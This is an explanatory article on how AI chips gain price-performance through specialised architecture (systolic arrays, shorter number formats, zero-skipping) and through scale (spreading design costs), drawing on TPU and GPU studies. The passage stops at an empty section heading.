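# How much more AI chips can gain from architecture and scale, beyond smaller transistors

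## What does it mean for a chip to improve through its architecture?

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. That arithmetic has become cheaper partly because manufacturers have shrunk transistors, the microscopic switches that a modern chip contains by the billion, and made them use less power. Designers have also found better ways to arrange the transistors, and a company that sells many copies of one design can spread the cost of designing it. Smaller transistors are the best-known of these causes. Anyone forecasting AI should also care how much arrangement and scale have added and could still add, because the amount of computation a dollar buys affects how large a model a developer can afford to train.

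### What a processor does with its transistors

A chip's architecture is the way its designers divide its transistors among different jobs and connect them. A transistor either passes current or blocks it, but thousands of them wired together can multiply two numbers or store data, depending on the wiring. Many of the others fetch instructions, determine which can run next, and move data to where it will be used next.

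The best division depends on the work. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes an artificial neuron as taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing the result through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, and one pass through it needs a million multiplications and about as many additions. This is the same as multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. If the chip processes 200 such lists at once, they form a matrix too. This is why *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) can describe the core of AI work as multiplying matrices and vectors. The sequence of steps is fixed in advance and most of the multiplications do not depend on one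 another, so a chip for this work needs many multipliers, a way to feed them data, and very little circuitry for determining what to do next.

A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server, has the opposite balance because it has to run any program. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, describe a typical modern core with up to 60 instructions in progress at once. About a quarter of those are branches, points where the program could take either of two paths, so the hardware guesses the path and starts work on it early. To waste no more than 10% of its work, the core would have to guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time. The Intel chip they examined wasted 19% of its instructions on average. The guessing is worthwhile for ordinary software but mostly useless for matrix multiplication.

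Graphics processing units (GPUs) were developed for computer games, which require a chip to apply the same operation to many pixels. Their designers could therefore have one piece of control logic drive many arithmetic units, each executing the same instruction on different data. In 2017 Nvidia, which dominates the GPU market, added "Tensor Cores" to its datacentre GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the first version performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, while an ordinary GPU core performs one step per cycle.

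Google went further with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it has run in its datacentres since 2015. The first TPU has a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-and-add units for 8-bit whole numbers. According to Jouppi and colleagues, arithmetic takes up 30% of the chip's area, data buffers 37% and control 2%. The chip has no caches (small memories that hold data a program is likely to use again) and no branch prediction.

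Sources define "application-specific integrated circuit", or ASIC, differently. Jouppi and colleagues call the TPU an ASIC. Hennessy and Patterson reserve the term for chips with a single function and code that rarely changes. They class GPUs and TPUs as "domain-specific architectures", or accelerators, which are programmable but good at only one family of tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, also counts both as accelerators, and its dataset of more than 180 AI accelerators leaves out CPUs. The forum essay *Transformative AI and Compute*, from around 2021, places all of these chips on a spectrum from flexible to efficient, with Bitcoin-mining chips that compute one function at the efficient end. Its remark that AI had not yet seen its ASICs is true only if the term means single-function chips. By Epoch AI's count, spending on Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2,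 which are ASICs in the broader sense, passed a billion dollars each in the last quarter of 2025.

### Why designers turned to specialisation

For a long time, specialising chips brought little benefit because general-purpose chips improved so quickly. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. This prediction, known as Moore's law, is about how many transistors fit and does not directly cover speed or power.

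The claim about power came from Robert Dennard. Dennard scaling is the rule that as transistors shrink, the power each one uses falls in step, so that a square millimetre of chip goes on using the same power however many transistors it holds. The reason is visible in a formula that Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, gives for the power of a switching circuit:

power = frequency × capacitance × voltage²

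Capacitance is, roughly, how much charge the circuit moves for each volt. Suppose a new manufacturing generation makes every dimension 1.4 times smaller, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. In the ideal case, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the frequency can rise by the same factor. Power per transistor changes by 1.4 × (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)², which is about a half. The chip then has twice the transistors and runs 40% faster, but produces the same heat as before.

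All of this depends on the voltage falling. It stopped falling because, below a certain level, transistors leak current even when they are switched off. At a constant voltage, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so the heat from a square millimetre doubles every generation. Even if the clock speed is also held constant, the heat still rises by about 40%. Hennessy and Patterson say that Dennard scaling slowed in 2007 and had nearly disappeared by 2012. Moore's law has weakened more gradually. They see it slowing from about 2000, and by 2018 chips contained one-fifteenth as many transistors as Moore had predicted.

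Manufacturers first responded by putting several processor cores on each chip. This didn't solve the power problem, since every active core uses power whether or not it does anything useful. Most programs also have some part that must run in sequence, and even if that part is only 1% of the work, a 64-core chip falls well short of a 64-fold speedup. Hennessy and Patterson's chart of CPU performance shows growth slowing from 52% a year in the best period to 23%, then 12%, and finally about 3%.

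Designers had more transistors than they could switch at once without overheating the chip, and unused transistors still cost money (Hennessy, 2020). When heat limits how much switching a chip can do, the remaining way to get more arithmetic is to use less of the switching for everything else. There was plenty to save, because fetching instructions and data takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

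Demand mattered as well as physics. Google's engineers had been discussing special hardware since 2006 but kept concluding that their few suitable programs could run almost free on spare CPUs. They changed their minds in 2013, after calculating that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require doubling the company's datacentres. The end of Dennard scaling made it expensive to keep using CPUs, but a custom chip was worth designing only once there was large and fairly uniform demand.

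### Counting computation per dollar

A faster chip may not do more computation per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's top GPU of 2025 cost almost five times as much as that year's top server and workstation CPUs and used two to three times as much power. Whether the GPU is worth it depends on how much more it computes. Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Computation is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second.

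The simpler of two ways to calculate price-performance is to divide a chip's peak speed by its purchase price. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about $26,000. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion FLOP/s, or 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar. On 32-bit numbers the chip is about 15 times slower, which gives about 2.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the precision first. For example, Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance and leaves out running costs, and it notes that AI training usually runs at lower precision.

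The fuller version counts all the operations a chip performs in its working life and divides by everything its owner pays:

operations per dollar = (peak speed × utilisation × lifetime) ÷ (purchase price + cost of power)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it delivers in practice. The example here is a hypothetical chip that costs $25,000, has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, draws one kilowatt around the clock, runs at 40% utilisation and lasts four years. At the rates in Epoch AI's model of a large US datacentre (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 14% for cooling and other overhead), its electricity costs about $830 a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

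| Invented chip | Cost over its life | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $28,300 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Half the purchase price | $15,800 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Half the power | $26,700 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 60% utilisation | $28,300 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Two-year life | $26,700 | 0.95 × 10¹⁸ |

Only the change in purchase price would show up in the simple version.

Performance per watt matters even though electricity is a small share of the cost of AI. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing four large models. But supplying power also requires building substations and cooling, and a site with a fixed power supply can only do more computation if its chips do more per watt. In the TPU paper, Google used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar because the two go together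 and it did not want to publish what it pays for chips.

Lifetime matters more and is harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt datacentre costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value at the rate newer chips improve on it, rather than over a fixed lifetime, so after a year it is worth 72% of what it cost. On that view, faster progress shortens a chip's useful life, which therefore depends partly on the progress one is trying to measure.

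### Peak and delivered performance

Much of what architects do affects utilisation but not peak performance. An Epoch AI study with data to 2023 put utilisation at 20% to 70% of peak for training neural networks. The first TPU had a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. On six of Google's own applications, it delivered between 2.8 and 86 trillion, averaging 21.4 trillion.

The main reason was memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between memory and the arithmetic units. To keep its multipliers busy, the TPU needed to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps with every byte of weights it loaded. One of the six applications did only 64, which limited it to just under 5% of the peak, or 4.4 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 3.7 trillion. Another application, a convolutional network (which applies the same weights at many positions in its input), did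 2,888 steps per byte and reached 86 trillion operations per second. The researchers also modelled a TPU with the faster memory of a contemporary GPU and found that it would run roughly three times as fast on average. Its peak speed would have been the same, so this gain would not have appeared in a comparison of the peak speeds on specification sheets.

### Splitting the gain

To ask how much architecture contributes, one needs a way to separate it from the rest:

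total gain = process gain × architecture gain × change in price per unit of hardware

Process gain is how much faster the old design would run if it were built with the new transistors. Architecture gain is how much faster the new design runs than the old design would on those same transistors. The last term is the old price divided by the new price, so it is below one when the price rises. The "unit of hardware" should be an amount of silicon rather than "a chip", because Nvidia's GPUs from 2024 on join more than one piece of silicon, and doubling the silicon improves neither the transistors nor the design.

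Here is an invented example with two chips of equal area. The old one does 100 trillion FLOP/s and costs $10,000. The new one does 800 trillion and costs $16,000. Engineers estimate that the old design would have reached 200 trillion on the new transistors. The process gain is therefore 200/100, or 2, the architecture gain is 800/200, or 4, and the price term is 10,000/16,000, or 0.625. Their product is 5, which matches the rise from 10 billion to 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Forecasters often express these changes in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because they can then add them instead of multiplying: 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.7.

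The price term includes everything that affects a chip's price, including the seller's profit. By Epoch AI's figures, a TPU v6e is almost six times as good value as an H100, but those figures use what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what Nvidia charges customers for the H100. Some of the gap is therefore Nvidia's profit margin, not a difference in design.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines used much the same split. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she forecast a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years by multiplying a factor of 3 for better transistors, 6 for chip design suited to neural networks, and three factors of 2 for lower prices and larger scale. One of the factors of 2 combines economies of scale with "greater specialization", so even this breakdown counts some architectural gains under price.

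The split between process and architecture is partly a convention. The invented chips could also be compared in the other order, by building the new design with the old transistors. The full design would not fit, so designers would have to cut down its matrix units and memory, and the result might reach 250 trillion FLOP/s. The architecture gain would then be 2.5 and the process gain 3.2. The product is still 8, and both splits are valid. They differ because the new design improves performance more when there are more transistors to build it with, and that joint effect has to be counted under either process or architecture.

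Real chips have the same ambiguity. The simplified processors that Hennessy and Patterson pioneered in the 1980s were clearly an architectural advance, but the two say they became possible because Moore's law had provided enough transistors to fit a full 32-bit processor and its caches on one chip. Hennessy attributes the rise in clock speeds from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz to both technology and architecture, without estimating how much each contributed.

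The size of the architecture gain also depends on the unit of performance. If a designer halves the number of bits per number and the chip runs twice as fast, counting operations per second gives an architecture gain of 2. Epoch AI's recent price-performance series multiplies operations by bits, so the same change registers no gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues want the number format held fixed. They object to "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress, because it mixes 16-bit and 4-bit figures and so gives nearly double the rate they find.

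## Why do chips built for neural networks do more work per transistor and per joule?

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to handle instructions and data rather than to do arithmetic. A chip for neural networks saves energy mainly by doing this handling once for hundreds or thousands of operations. It can also use numbers with fewer bits and skip multiplications by zero. Most of these changes save transistors too, since less control circuitry leaves more room for multipliers.

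### What arithmetic and memory cost

The usual reference for these energy figures is *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, a 2014 conference talk by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. The table gives his figures for arithmetic, as *Quantized Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2017) reproduces them, and figures for memory from *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016), all in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. All the figures are for the 45 nm process node, a manufacturing generation from about 2008, so current chips need less energy for the same arithmetic.

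| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit whole numbers | 3.1 |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
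| Access 16 bits in a set of 16 registers | 0.12 |
| Access 16 bits in a 4,000-word on-chip memory | 8 |
| Access 16 bits in a 32,000-word on-chip memory | 11 |
| Access 16 bits in main memory (DRAM) | 640 |

Registers are tiny memories next to the arithmetic units. Using a larger memory takes more energy because the data travels along longer wires, and DRAM is on separate chips. Fetching one 16-bit number from DRAM takes as much energy as 3,200 multiplications of 8-bit numbers.

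These figures are approximate, and *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016), which reproduces some of Horowitz's numbers, calls them rough. *Dark Memory* gives 0.18 pJ for adding two 16-bit whole numbers, which is more than Horowitz's figure for 32-bit ones. But the case for specialisation rests on differences of tens or thousands of times, so an error of two or three times in one row doesn't affect it much.

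### Sharing an instruction among many operations

The table leaves out the energy used to handle instructions. Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, estimated it by specialising a general-purpose chip step by step. Their task was compressing high-definition video in H.264 format, for which companies already made fixed-function chips. They started with four simple processor cores, which used 500 times as much energy as a fixed-function chip doing the same job.

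Each instruction on these cores took about 140 pJ at the 90 nm node. The 8- to 16-bit integer arithmetic that video compression needs takes a few tenths of a picojoule. Hameed and colleagues calculated that eliminating instruction fetches alone would improve energy efficiency by less than a third, because caches, registers and control circuits also used a lot of energy. Even if only the arithmetic units had used energy, the saving would have been a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 25 presumably came from reducing waste within those units, since many instructions only calculated addresses or moved data, and the units were wider than the numbers they processed.

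Hameed and colleagues first tried the kinds of parallelism that CPUs and GPUs already have. They added vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once (8 to 18 here), and let each core start two or three operations per cycle. They also merged common sequences of instructions into single ones. These changes made the chip 14 times as fast and cut its energy use to a tenth, but it still used 50 times as much energy as the fixed-function chip. About 90% of the energy was still overhead, because the operations use so little energy that doing 10 or 20 per instruction doesn't make up for the energy the instruction itself uses.

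They then built special units for each part of the algorithm. The largest part, motion estimation, finds where a block of pixels was in an earlier frame by comparing the block with many possible positions. The new unit compares all 256 pixels of a 16 × 16 block in one cycle and immediately adds up the differences. Its registers can shift the whole image by a pixel in any direction, so trying the next position requires hardly any new data. For this part of the task, energy efficiency was 200 to 300 times that of the original cores and within a factor of three of the fixed-function chip's.

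The last stage of compression, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, was harder to improve. Each step depends on the one before, so vector instructions couldn't help, and the first round of changes made the stage only 1.1 times as fast. After the researchers restructured its main loop and designed new instructions for it, it ran 17 times as fast as it had originally and used an eighth of the energy. This stage started out using less than 2% of the chip's energy, but once the other stages had improved, it used more than any of them. Overall, the customised chip matched the speed of the fixed-function one in a similar area, using less than three times the energy.

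The gain would have been much smaller for other kinds of work. Hameed and colleagues point out that a floating-point operation uses about ten times as much energy as the small whole-number operations in their encoder, so a processor that does ten floating-point operations per instruction is already close to the best possible efficiency. Custom hardware also does little for a program that spends most of its energy on memory. A neural network that used 32-bit floating-point numbers and fetched them from DRAM for every multiplication would gain little for both reasons. Specialisation helps neural networks because they can reuse data many times and tolerate shorter numbers.

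### Reusing data in a systolic array

Google's first TPU has 65,536 multipliers. If each one read its own numbers from on-chip memory, at 8 to 11 pJ per access, the reads would use far more energy than the multiplications. A systolic array reduces these reads by arranging the multipliers in a grid and passing numbers between neighbours, so each number is read from memory once and is then available to a whole row. Norman Jouppi, the senior architect of the first TPU, says in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that researchers proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s but mainstream computer architects largely forgot them.

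A 2 × 2 array can show how it works. In this example, the array multiplies two inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix of weights with 5, 6 in the top row and 7, 8 in the bottom row. Each cell holds one weight. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one cycle later. In every cycle, a cell multiplies the number that has just arrived by its weight, adds the product to the sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down and the input number to the right.

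| Cycle | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The bottom row outputs the results, in bold, which are (19, 22) for the first input and (43, 50) for the second. The array has done eight multiplications but read only eight numbers from memory, four weights and four input values. Reading both numbers separately for each multiplication would have taken 16 reads.

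The saving grows with the array. For an n × n array and B inputs, the two counts are:

separate reads = 2 × B × n²

systolic reads = B × n + n²

With the TPU's 256 × 256 array and 200 inputs, the first formula gives about 26 million reads and the second about 117,000, so the array makes 225 times fewer reads. With a single input, it makes only half as many, because the chip uses each weight it loads only once. Chips of this type therefore run many inputs together in a batch.

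These figures give a rough estimate of the energy that one multiply-and-add takes on different chips, using 8-bit numbers and a 32-bit running total. The arithmetic takes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 pJ on any of them. A simple core needs at least four instructions: two to load the numbers, one to multiply and one to add. Each instruction takes 140 pJ at 90 nm. Moving to 45 nm halves the circuit's dimensions, which, by the formula for switching power, cuts the energy per operation by a factor of eight if the voltage also halves and by a factor of two if the voltage stays the same. An instruction at 45 nm therefore takes 18 to 70 pJ, and four take 70 to 280 pJ.

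Each cell in the systolic array has to hold an 8-bit input and a 32-bit sum for its neighbours. This takes about 0.3 pJ, assuming it uses as much energy as a small register. Fetching the input from on-chip memory takes about 5.5 pJ, but 256 cells share that input, so the fetch adds about 0.02 pJ per cell. Storing the finished sums adds roughly 0.1 pJ.

| Chip | Energy per multiply-and-add (pJ) |
|---|---|
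| Simple core, one pair of numbers at a time | 70–280 |
| The same core with 16-wide vector instructions, at best | 4–18 |
| 256 × 256 systolic array, weights already loaded | about 0.7 |

The estimate for the array leaves out the energy for fetching weights from DRAM, about 320 pJ for each 8-bit weight. This adds only 0.1 pJ per multiply-and-add for the convolutional network that used each weight 2,888 times. It adds 1.6 pJ for Google's most common application, which used each weight 200 times, and 5 pJ for the one that used each weight only 64 times. In the last two cases, fetching the weights takes more energy than everything inside the array. A better multiplier would therefore save little energy, as Hameed and colleagues would also predict for work that memory dominates.

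Making the array bigger doesn't necessarily help either. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with a 512 × 512 array and found that it was slightly slower on average. One of their applications has a 600 × 600 weight matrix, which the existing array handles in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds. The larger array needs four pieces, but each takes four times as long to load, for a total of 32 microseconds. The nine small pieces cover an area of 768 × 768 and the four large ones 1,024 × 1,024, so about two-thirds of the cells in the larger array do no useful work.

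### Using shorter numbers

The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the length of its numbers, because it works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply two 4-digit numbers by hand, you multiply every digit of the first by every digit of the second, which makes 16 small products, and then add them up. A hardware multiplier does the same with bits. It needs about 64 one-bit products for two 8-bit numbers and 1,024 for two 32-bit numbers, with a similar number of small adders to combine them. In Horowitz's figures, going from 8 to 32 bits raises the energy of a multiplication from 0.2 to 3.1 pJ, a factor of 15.5, which is close to the 16-fold increase in one-bit products. An addition works through the bits only once, and its energy rises by a factor of about three. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* uses the same square rule to convert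 its estimates from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers.

The TPU's speed follows this rule. Its multipliers take 8-bit numbers, but a 16-bit number can be split into an upper and a lower half. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers then takes four 8-bit multiplications, so the TPU runs at a quarter of its normal speed when both the weights and the inputs have 16 bits, and at half speed when only one of them does.

A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. To multiply two of these numbers, the hardware multiplies the digits but only adds the exponents, so the square rule applies only to the digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, so its multiplier needs about 576 one-bit products. A standard 16-bit number has 11, so its multiplier needs about 121.

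Google's second TPU used a different 16-bit format, BF16, which has 8 significant bits, so multiplying two numbers takes about 64 products. The saved bits go to the exponent, which gives BF16 the same range as a 32-bit number. Jouppi says the standard 16-bit format didn't have enough range for training, and that Google's software was already storing 32-bit numbers in this shortened form to save space. The designers could therefore build smaller multipliers, add up their outputs at 32 bits, and get the same results as before.

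Shorter numbers save less on memory than on multiplication. Halving their length halves the data moved, so an application whose speed depends on memory can run at most twice as fast, even though its multipliers could shrink to a quarter of the size. Shorter numbers are also useful only if the network still gives good answers. Jouppi and colleagues found that 8 bits were usually enough for inference (running a trained network), while developers in 2017 did nearly all training in floating point.

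### Skipping zeros

Many multiplications in a neural network have zero as a factor. Some zeros come from the function that turns negative numbers into zero after each layer. Developers can create more by deleting weights close to zero, since these barely affect the result. Jouppi and colleagues describe a research chip, the Efficient Inference Engine, that relies on first removing about 90% of a network's weights.

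Skipping zeros tends to speed up a chip less than the number of zeros suggests. Another research design, Cnvlutin, skips inputs that are zero. In its tests, 44% of inputs were zero, so skipping them all with no overhead would have made the chip 1.8 times as fast, but the average speedup was 1.4 times.

Skipping zeros is especially hard for a systolic array because it depends on numbers arriving at fixed times. A cell that receives a zero can switch off its multiplier for a cycle, which saves energy but no time. To save time as well, the chip has to find the nonzero numbers and send them to free multipliers, which requires some of the control circuitry that the designers had removed. Google left this feature out of its first TPU because the project schedule was too tight.

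### How good was the first TPU?

Jouppi and colleagues tested their chip, the TPU, on six applications that made up 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's datacentres. Networks in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer accounted for 61% of the total, LSTMs (networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of it) for 29%, and convolutional networks for 5%. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80, both in servers that Google was running at the time. Intel made the Haswell on a 22 nm process, while the K80 and the TPU were both 28 nm chips. The TPU therefore had no advantage from smaller transistors, and it was less than half the size of the Haswell.

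| Relative to the Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, plain (geometric) average of the six | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Speed, weighted by Google's use | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 1.2–2.1 | 17–34 |
| Performance per watt, without the host CPU's power | 1.7–2.9 | 41–83 |

This is the source of the well-known claim that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast. Those figures are averages, and the speedup varied widely between networks. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one convolutional network but only 1.2 times as fast on one of the LSTMs.

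Part of the TPU's advantage over the CPU came from lower precision. The TPU used 8-bit whole numbers, while the CPU results were for floating point. Haswell has 8-bit instructions too, but using them efficiently took so much work that Google's engineers did it for only one network, which then ran about 3.5 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues say that a similar speedup on all six networks would have cut the 41–83 range to 12–24. The same correction to the whole-server figures leaves a factor of about 5 to 10, which seems a fairer measure of what the TPU's design added beyond its number format. It also roughly agrees with the energy estimate above, where the array beats a core with vector instructions by a factor of 6 to 25, though real chips also spend time waiting for memory and the match may be partly luck.

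The K80 had no fast 8-bit mode, so it couldn't have benefited in the same way. By Horowitz's figures, a multiply-and-add on 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 4.6 pJ, about 15 times as much energy as one on 8-bit whole numbers. The TPU had 25 times as many multipliers as the K80, and the shorter numbers probably account for most of that difference.

Google's deadlines also favoured the TPU. The developers of Google's most common TPU application required an answer within 7 milliseconds in 99% of cases. CPUs and GPUs are more efficient with large batches, but a large batch takes longer to finish, so under this limit the CPU reached only 42% of its maximum speed and the GPU 37%. The TPU reached 80%. The TPU was 17 times as fast as the GPU on this application with the deadline, and would have been about 8 times as fast without it. Training has no such deadlines, so a company choosing chips for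 training can expect the smaller advantage.

The K80 was also dated by the time the paper came out. Google had ruled out one newer Nvidia design because it didn't protect its internal memory against errors. Nvidia's P40, which came too late for the test, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak. The TPU's peak performance per watt of rated power was 66 times the K80's, but only 6.5 times the P40's. The P40's improvement over the K80 came partly from its newer 16 nm transistors, not just its design.

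Google designed the TPU in 15 months and gave it slow memory, which held back its test results. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that with the K80 GPU's type of memory, it would have had nearly 70 times the GPU's performance per watt and 200 times the CPU's, excluding the host's power. The short schedule also left the chip with few energy-saving features. At a tenth of its full load, a TPU drew 88% of its full power, while the CPU drew 56%, so the TPU's measured advantage in performance per watt shrinks when the chips are not busy. A ceiling on future gains based on the TPU's results varies severalfold depending on which of these figures is used.

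### How GPUs adopted the same ideas

Nvidia's Tensor Cores work much like the TPU's array, but on a smaller scale. An instruction uses 18 to 70 pJ, and sharing it among the 64 multiply-and-add steps of a 4 × 4 matrix product reduces that to between 0.3 and 1.1 pJ per step. The arithmetic uses about 2 pJ per step if the chip multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers and adds the products at 32 bits. Eliminating the remaining instruction overhead would therefore save at most about a third of the energy. This is consistent with Hameed and colleagues' argument about floating point, since at 2 pJ per step, a few dozen steps are enough to match the energy of an instruction.

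Nvidia's H100 processes 16-bit numbers on its Tensor Cores about 15 times as fast as 32-bit numbers on its ordinary cores. The square rule for multipliers would explain a four- or fivefold speedup. Most of the rest probably comes from processing whole matrices at a time, which lets the chip fit in more multipliers and keep them supplied with data.

TPUs may still have an advantage in reusing data. A Tensor Core's 4 × 4 unit uses each number it reads only four times, while a TPU's 256 × 256 array uses each input 256 times. The energy this saves depends on where the numbers are stored. If a Tensor Core read them from a 4,000-word memory, the reads would use 4 pJ per multiply-and-add, twice as much as the arithmetic. Reading them from a set of 64 registers would use about 0.1 pJ. GPU designers can therefore remove most of this advantage by keeping data in small stores near the multipliers, or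 by making the matrix units larger.

TPUs became less specialised as GPUs became more so. The first TPU could only run networks that had already been trained. The second also had to train them, and Jouppi says Google started its design from a conventional vector processor, for which programmers already had compilers, and added matrix units. The result is similar to a GPU with Tensor Cores, since both are programmable processors with large blocks of multipliers attached. TPUs and GPUs of the same generation now both use short numbers and share instructions among many operations, so there is no obvious reason for either to have a 15-fold lead in arithmetic.

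Google's later innovations have mostly been outside the multiplier. Jouppi says the links between TPUs are 50 times as fast as Ethernet, the standard datacentre network, and cost a tenth as much. The fourth-generation TPU supercomputer has optical switches that can rearrange the connections among its chips, and special hardware for embeddings, the large tables in which a network looks up a list of numbers for each word or product (Jouppi, 2023).

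## How does scale lower the price of computation?

A company can use scale by making more copies of one chip design, putting more silicon into each chip, or linking many chips into one machine, as Google does with its TPUs. Making more copies lowers the cost of each chip, but each additional copy lowers it by less. Larger chips and machines mostly add speed, and they lower the cost per operation only if they save something else, such as servers or idle time. The largest possible saving at present would come from paying less profit to the seller, which has nothing to do with how the chip works.

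### Spreading the cost of a design

A company pays the cost of designing a chip once, whether it makes a hundred copies or a million. This is the chip's non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), and it enters the cost of each copy like this:

unit cost = NRE ÷ number of chips + manufacturing cost

NRE covers engineers, design software, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, and masks, the patterned plates factories use to print the circuit onto silicon. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts the cost of a new design at hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost of one set of advanced masks at tens of millions. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so most designs need more than one set.

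Many published estimates of chip design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), and they are probably too high. IBS estimates that designing a large 2 nm chip costs $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for checking the design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. But TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* points out that this estimate is for a company starting with no designs of its own. Wong and colleagues say that only 20–30% of the logic in most modern chips is new in-house work.

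IBS has also lowered its estimates for older nodes. Its figure for a 16 nm chip fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* calculates that a similar discount would cut the 2018 estimate for 5 nm from $542 million to about $280 million. It also cites Innovium, a maker of networking chips, which built its first chip with $150 million.

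A company that needs a lot of computation can buy chips at a price p or design its own. Suppose each of its own chips does the work of s bought ones and costs c to manufacture. Designing is cheaper once NRE + c × N is less than s × p × N, so the break-even number of chips is

N = NRE ÷ (s × p − c)

Epoch AI's prices allow a rough calculation for Google. An H100 costs $26,000, and the TPU v6e offers 5.88 times its peak performance per dollar, so TPUs that match one H100's peak performance cost Google about $4,400. If that much TPU hardware counts as one chip, s is 1 and each chip saves about $21,600. The table gives the break-even number of chips for three design costs and shows how it would change if the bought chip were cheaper.

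| NRE | Bought chip at $26,000 | At $13,000 | At $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280 million | 13,000 | 33,000 | 175,000 |
| $542 million | 25,000 | 63,000 | 339,000 |
| $725 million | 34,000 | 84,000 | 453,000 |

The cost of silicon hardly affects the first column. IBS's estimates imply a price of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips. A wafer fits about 64 dies (individual pieces of silicon) of 800 mm², roughly the size of an H100's. If half of them are faulty, each good one costs $625. If that were the whole manufacturing cost, a $542 million design would break even at 21,000 chips instead of 25,000.

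Google is far past this point. In Epoch AI's data, spending on the TPU v6e came to about $10 billion by the end of 2025, enough for the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. Spread over that many, a fixed cost of $542 million adds about $240 per H100 equivalent, or 5% of the total cost. Doubling production would save less than 3%, so Google already has nearly all the savings it can get from spreading the fixed cost.

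For a start-up that needs only 5,000 chips, the same design would add $108,000 to the cost of each. The start-up can reduce NRE by using an older process node. *Defying Moore*, a simulation study of AI chips, describes a 12 nm design that ran a standard set of AI tasks more than twice as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100. The simulated die is 498 mm², compared with 840 mm² for the A100, and a 7 nm wafer costs 1.69 times as much as a 12 nm one, so the silicon would cost about a third as much before counting faulty dies. The saving is hypothetical until someone builds the chip and writes the software for it.

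### How long a specialised chip stays ahead

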